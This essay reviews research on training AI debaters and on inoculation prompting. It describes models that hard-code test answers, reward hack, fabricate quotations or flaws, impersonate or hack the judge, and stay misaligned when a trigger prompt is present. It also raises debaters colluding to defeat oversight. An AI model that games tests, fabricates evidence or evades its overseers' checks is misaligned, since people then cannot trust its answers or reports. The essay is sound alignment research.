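The prompt worked only if it described the behaviour. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error worked, but a similarly worded prompt saying only that users often ask for code did not. This matters for debate because a prompt can describe a role without mentioning the tactics the role will reward.

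A role's name can be enough to keep a trained behaviour inside the role if the model already associates the name with that behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals under one of those names. "You are Bob" kept Spanish from spreading beyond the prompt about as well as a direct request for Spanish did, while "You are Alice" was less effective at containing capitals. Language models are trained on a lot of text about debaters and defence lawyers, so assigning those roles may contain one-sided argument, but probably not invented quotations.

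However, even with inoculation, the models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code when nobody asked for it. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because their prompt described malice in general, not that specific habit. Similarly, a debater could avoid becoming broadly dishonest but still invent a flaw when asked to review a proof.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested smaller open-weight models on four tasks. In one, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems than without that request. With two of the four wordings they tried, it also solved more problems than it had before training.

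For another task, on persuasion, the researchers trained a model on replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, picking replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful response" during training made the model's later replies less abusive and, as rated by another model, slightly more persuasive. A debater might therefore keep its skill at arguing while losing an unwanted way of doing it. But while abuse is easy to name in a prompt, developers may not know in advance which misleading tactics a debater will discover.

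Inoculation was also fragile. One prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective at preventing flattery. In two of six models, inoculation increased compliance with requests for the bad behaviour, which would strengthen the capability conclusion. Preliminary experiments suggested that protection weakens with longer training, so it may weaken in debate training, where runs are long.

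Wichers and colleagues offer a way to choose a prompt. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, and none of the prompts drew out any cheating.

### The same idea in reinforcement learning

Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. Debate training mostly rewards a model for its own attempts, so a study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic (2025) is more relevant. Their models learned to reward hack, or earn reward by cheating on a task, during reinforcement learning like that used for Anthropic's products. The researchers changed the prompt to present the cheating as acceptable, then measured misbehaviour on other tasks without that prompt.

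*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new framing cut the broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. This is the best evidence for the reply about roles. Like debaters, these models learned from their own outputs and reasoned before answering. The result suggests that a model can earn reward for bad behaviour without becoming nearly as bad elsewhere, if the prompt allows it.

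A reduction of 75% to 90% still leaves between a tenth and a quarter of the misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and others also took finished attempts, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was okay, and trained a model to imitate the results. The broader misbehaviour still occurred, especially on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

In the same project, ordinary safety training on conversations removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks. A model trained to debate could likewise answer plain questions honestly and still mislead people while reviewing work or carrying out a long task.

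### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A model that has learned to misbehave only after certain prompts may also misbehave after prompts its developers didn't intend. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model while training it on insecure code, and found that the prompt "You write secure code" brought back misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and found it in every kind of inoculation they tried.

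In one of their experiments, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The 90 questions all requested an unusual answer format. When the researchers requested that format without the prompt, nine of ten trained models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the prompt, those nine almost always did. The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect, even though the second contradicts the training prompt. The results varied widely between training runs.

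Their *Obvious Lies* experiment is closer to debate. The prompt told the model to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 wrong answers from another model. When the prompt was present, it then gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions, although the prompt told it to be truthful about them. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers instead, the rate fell to 11.6%, and prompts that merely resembled the original no longer had any effect.

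Including reasoning in the training data also helped. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong answers, using a longer prompt that presented the lying as a game. Under that prompt, 18.4% of its answers were misaligned when the training data left out the other model's reasoning, and 3.1% when the data included it. They suggest that the reasoning works as extra inoculation because it can state that the user wants a wrong answer. Debaters learn from their own attempts and reason privately, so both findings favour debate. But reasoning may not protect a critic that is told to be honest and attacks a sound proof anyway, because it can't truthfully reason that its instructions call for the attack.

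These experiments also weaken an earlier reassuring result. Betley and others had found no broad misalignment in models trained to write insecure code for a class, the case most like defending an assigned answer. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training on GPT-4.1, then tested it with questions that used similar wording about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of these questions and to almost none of the ordinary ones. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

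Mixing good data with bad doesn't solve the problem. When 20% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked it to answer in a code template. Self-play also mixes data, since about half of each batch trains the model as Alice, the proposer, and half trains it as Bob. Training as Alice could make a debater look honest on ordinary questions without removing its dishonesty on prompts that resemble Bob's.

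#### Finding and reducing the leaks

Developers would want to know which prompts the network treats as similar to Bob's, and the wording is an imperfect guide. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on five kinds of harmful advice with the malicious-assistant prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. The training prompt asks for malice, so the second figure partly reflects obedience.

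Kwon and colleagues then tried many other prompts, recorded the network's internal state just before it began to answer, and measured how similar that state was to the average state during training. For the smaller model, the rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for a standard measure of text similarity. In a second experiment, on writing in capitals, text similarity did not help predict the behavior.

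A developer could use this method on a debater by collecting real requests for reviews and second opinions, finding those that put the network in a state most like Bob's, and checking the answers for invented flaws. This would focus the search on likely failures, but it wouldn't prove that there are no others. The correlations also don't show that the similar state causes the misbehaviour.

Some of the trained behaviour appears even when the prompt doesn't resemble those used in training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that this tends to happen more in models whose internal state has drifted further in a direction associated with recklessness. Using an invented word as the cue doesn't guarantee that the behaviour stays confined to that cue either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that replacing the invented word with English synonyms, or negating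 the prompt that contained it, often still triggered the bad behaviour, though the effect varied in strength between runs.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found a more effective remedy. They kept 5% of the training examples free of the bad behaviour and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. These clean examples had varied prompts that didn't ask for the bad behaviour, while the rest had the inoculation prompt. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the bad behaviour leaked less than when every example was inoculated. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt worked less well, so the prompts mattered as well as the repetition.

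For debate, this would mean training the model on honest reviews and honest answers to ordinary questions alongside its work as Bob. Alice's solutions aren't a substitute, because they always follow Alice's prompt and some of them are wrong. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that leakage rose substantially when the clean set contained some bad examples. Developers would therefore have to take honest reviews from problems whose answers they know, and hope the training generalizes to problems whose answers they don't know.

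### Two instructions for the same critic

DeepMind's critics earned the same reward under two prompts. One prompt told the critic to present the strongest evidence against Alice, so it was following instructions when it attacked a sound solution. The Honest Broker prompt told the critic to be honest, so the same attack was disobedient. By the logic of inoculation, the Honest Broker critic should generalise worse, because its prompt doesn't ask for the behaviour that training rewards.

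This inference doesn't seem to have been tested in published work. The Old Bailey prosecutors fit it loosely, since their prompt also asked for honesty and their fabrication spread to other persuasive roles. But that experiment had no comparison group whose prompt permitted fabrication. In the experiment with bloggers, telling the model that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect, although there was little general dishonesty to prevent. A critic told to be honest might also just learn to ignore that instruction, as Alice learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers.

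The Honest Broker prompt is also worrying because it gives Bob the instructions that a sincere user would give a reviewer. Even if role conditioning worked perfectly, a request for an honest review would cue Bob's behaviour. A prompt that openly asks for one-sided argument is less like what most users write, but the experiments where opposite prompts brought a behaviour back suggest that this difference gives only partial protection.

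Debaters with assigned sides are in a better position than the Honest Broker because their prompt asks them to defend an answer and they earn reward by defending it. If they also invent quotations, however, neither their prompt nor the one asking Bob for the strongest evidence accounts for that. Developers could explicitly ask for invented quotations, but debaters would then presumably invent more, leaving the judge with less genuine evidence.

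Recontextualization, a method that Dubiński and colleagues attribute to Azarbal and others (2026), might avoid this problem. The model generates its outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then is trained on them under a prompt that permits it. Bob could write his critiques under instructions to quote accurately. If a fabrication still earned reward, the model would be trained on it under a prompt that allowed fabrication. Recontextualization may fail too, though, because Anthropic's rewritten prompts failed and that method also changed the prompt after the model had produced its output.

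DeepMind's two prompts would be a good test of the inference. Kenton and colleagues report that both led to the same nitpicking, so if one critic became less honest than the other outside debate, the prompt would be the likely explanation. Experimenters could add a third critic whose prompt permits invented quotations. They would need to test all three on plain questions and on requests for reviews, with some wording similar to the training prompts and some less so. If all three were equally honest outside debate, whether a critic obeyed its prompt would matter less than one would expect from inoculation.

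### Discarding the critic

Kenton and colleagues defend Bob's lies on different grounds. They want Alice's solution to survive the strongest possible attack, so Bob should attack as hard as he can whether or not she is right. People will use only her first response, so "we mostly do not care about what precisely Bob is doing". Bob also sees her solution before choosing his attack. They consider this advantage partly desirable because it forces Alice to write a solution convincing enough to withstand any attack he chooses.

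This is a good defence of Bob as a source of feedback. If his lies rarely persuade the judge and his true objections often do, Alice learns to avoid real errors. But the defence covers only Bob's arguments, which developers discard. When Alice and Bob share weights, developers keep the model that was trained to write those arguments and then rely on it for honest answers.

Kenton and colleagues' observations suggest that the two roles stay somewhat separate. In the longer game with the weakened judge, Alice's rebuttals became as heated as Bob's critiques, but her opening solutions remained much as they were in the ordinary game. The same weights produced all three turns, so the model had learned to write differently in each. However, training rewarded each turn directly, and it rewarded Alice's turns for surviving criticism, so these observations don't show how the model behaves under prompts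 that debate training never used.

They also suggest that developers might sometimes run the full debate, including Bob, on a deployed model's answers to catch undesirable behaviour. A dishonest critic would cause more trouble there, because his false alarms would affect decisions about real work. They warn that misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge. If practice as Bob did make the shared network more dishonest, it could damage the check that debate is supposed to provide.

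#### Separate weights

Giving Alice and Bob separate weights would keep what Bob learns out of the deployed network, but it would double the memory needed and might leave one stronger than the other, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid. However, Kenton and colleagues think sharing weights may make the two roles interfere with each other's learning, and they had to use a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep multi-player training stable.

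To use fewer resources, developers could have the roles share most of their weights and give each role a small set of its own. They could then remove Bob's set along with Bob. The DeepMind experiments updated the whole network, so they don't show whether training only a small set of weights would be enough for Bob to learn his job.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe another option that keeps a single network. They trained models to show a bad behaviour mainly when the prompt contained both a request for it and a particular password, with wrong passwords as counterexamples. In their tests, even the most effective wrong or altered password produced much less of the behaviour than the right one. Developers could put such a password in Bob's prompt and strip it from users' messages. However, the models in these tests learned by imitation and were not rewarded for finding new tactics during training.

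Training Alice and Bob with separate weights keeps Alice from learning what the critic practises, but she still learns to convince the judge. In the longer game, she also learns to win an argument against Bob.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Developers could avoid the problem by leaving the critic untrained. The critic would sometimes be wrong, but it would not have learned to attack sound solutions for a reward. The evidence on whether this works is limited and conflicting.

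Gould and others studied the question in the first report from the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker model, acting as judge, then scored every combination. The researchers didn't train any weights, but imitated training by counting the outputs that scored best for their side more heavily.

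Suppose the critic draws 10 critiques at random from the pool of 50, with repeats allowed, and keeps the most damaging. The chance that this is the single most damaging critique in the pool is

1 − (49/50)^10 ≈ 0.18

compared with 0.02 for one random draw. Applying this kind of selection to solutions had large effects, and on some programming questions it produced judge hacking, with the proposer winning more often while its accuracy fell.

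On 28 difficult questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, the proposer was generally more accurate with a critic whose critiques were not selected than when it was optimised against the judge alone. Selecting the best critiques as well made almost no further difference. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. If the result about critics also held in real training, developers could get most of the benefit of debate without rewarding the critic.

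Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In preliminary runs with frozen critics, debate did no better than training Alice without an opponent, and they call training Bob alongside her "essential". They describe these runs in one sentence and give no figures. Gould and others found that an untrained critic did help, so the two teams disagree about that as well as about whether to train the critic.

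Differences between the judges may explain some of this. The judge in Gould and others gave its verdict in a single token, so it couldn't work through the problem first, whereas DeepMind's standard judge reasoned at length. A judge that can't solve a problem itself has more to gain from even a mediocre critique. Extra turns of debate also helped DeepMind's weakened judge more than its standard one.

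The two methods also put different pressures on the proposer. Selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes, but training can make a rare trick common over many rounds, as it did when Alice learned to impersonate the judge. An untrained critic might cope with selection but not with training. Gould and others similarly suggest that optimising the critic may help only once the proposer starts to exploit an untrained one. They consider their results inconclusive, partly because the uncertainty grew as they selected critiques more strongly. They had also switched off the critic's private reasoning to save money, so it often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which could make the judge suspicious of the real one.

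Developers might instead train a critic only on problems with known answers and freeze it before debates begin. They could reward it for classifying solutions correctly, as the DeepMind team did in one experiment, so it would never have been rewarded for attacking a correct solution. But Alice would keep learning against an opponent that couldn't adapt, and Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward to find its flaws eventually.
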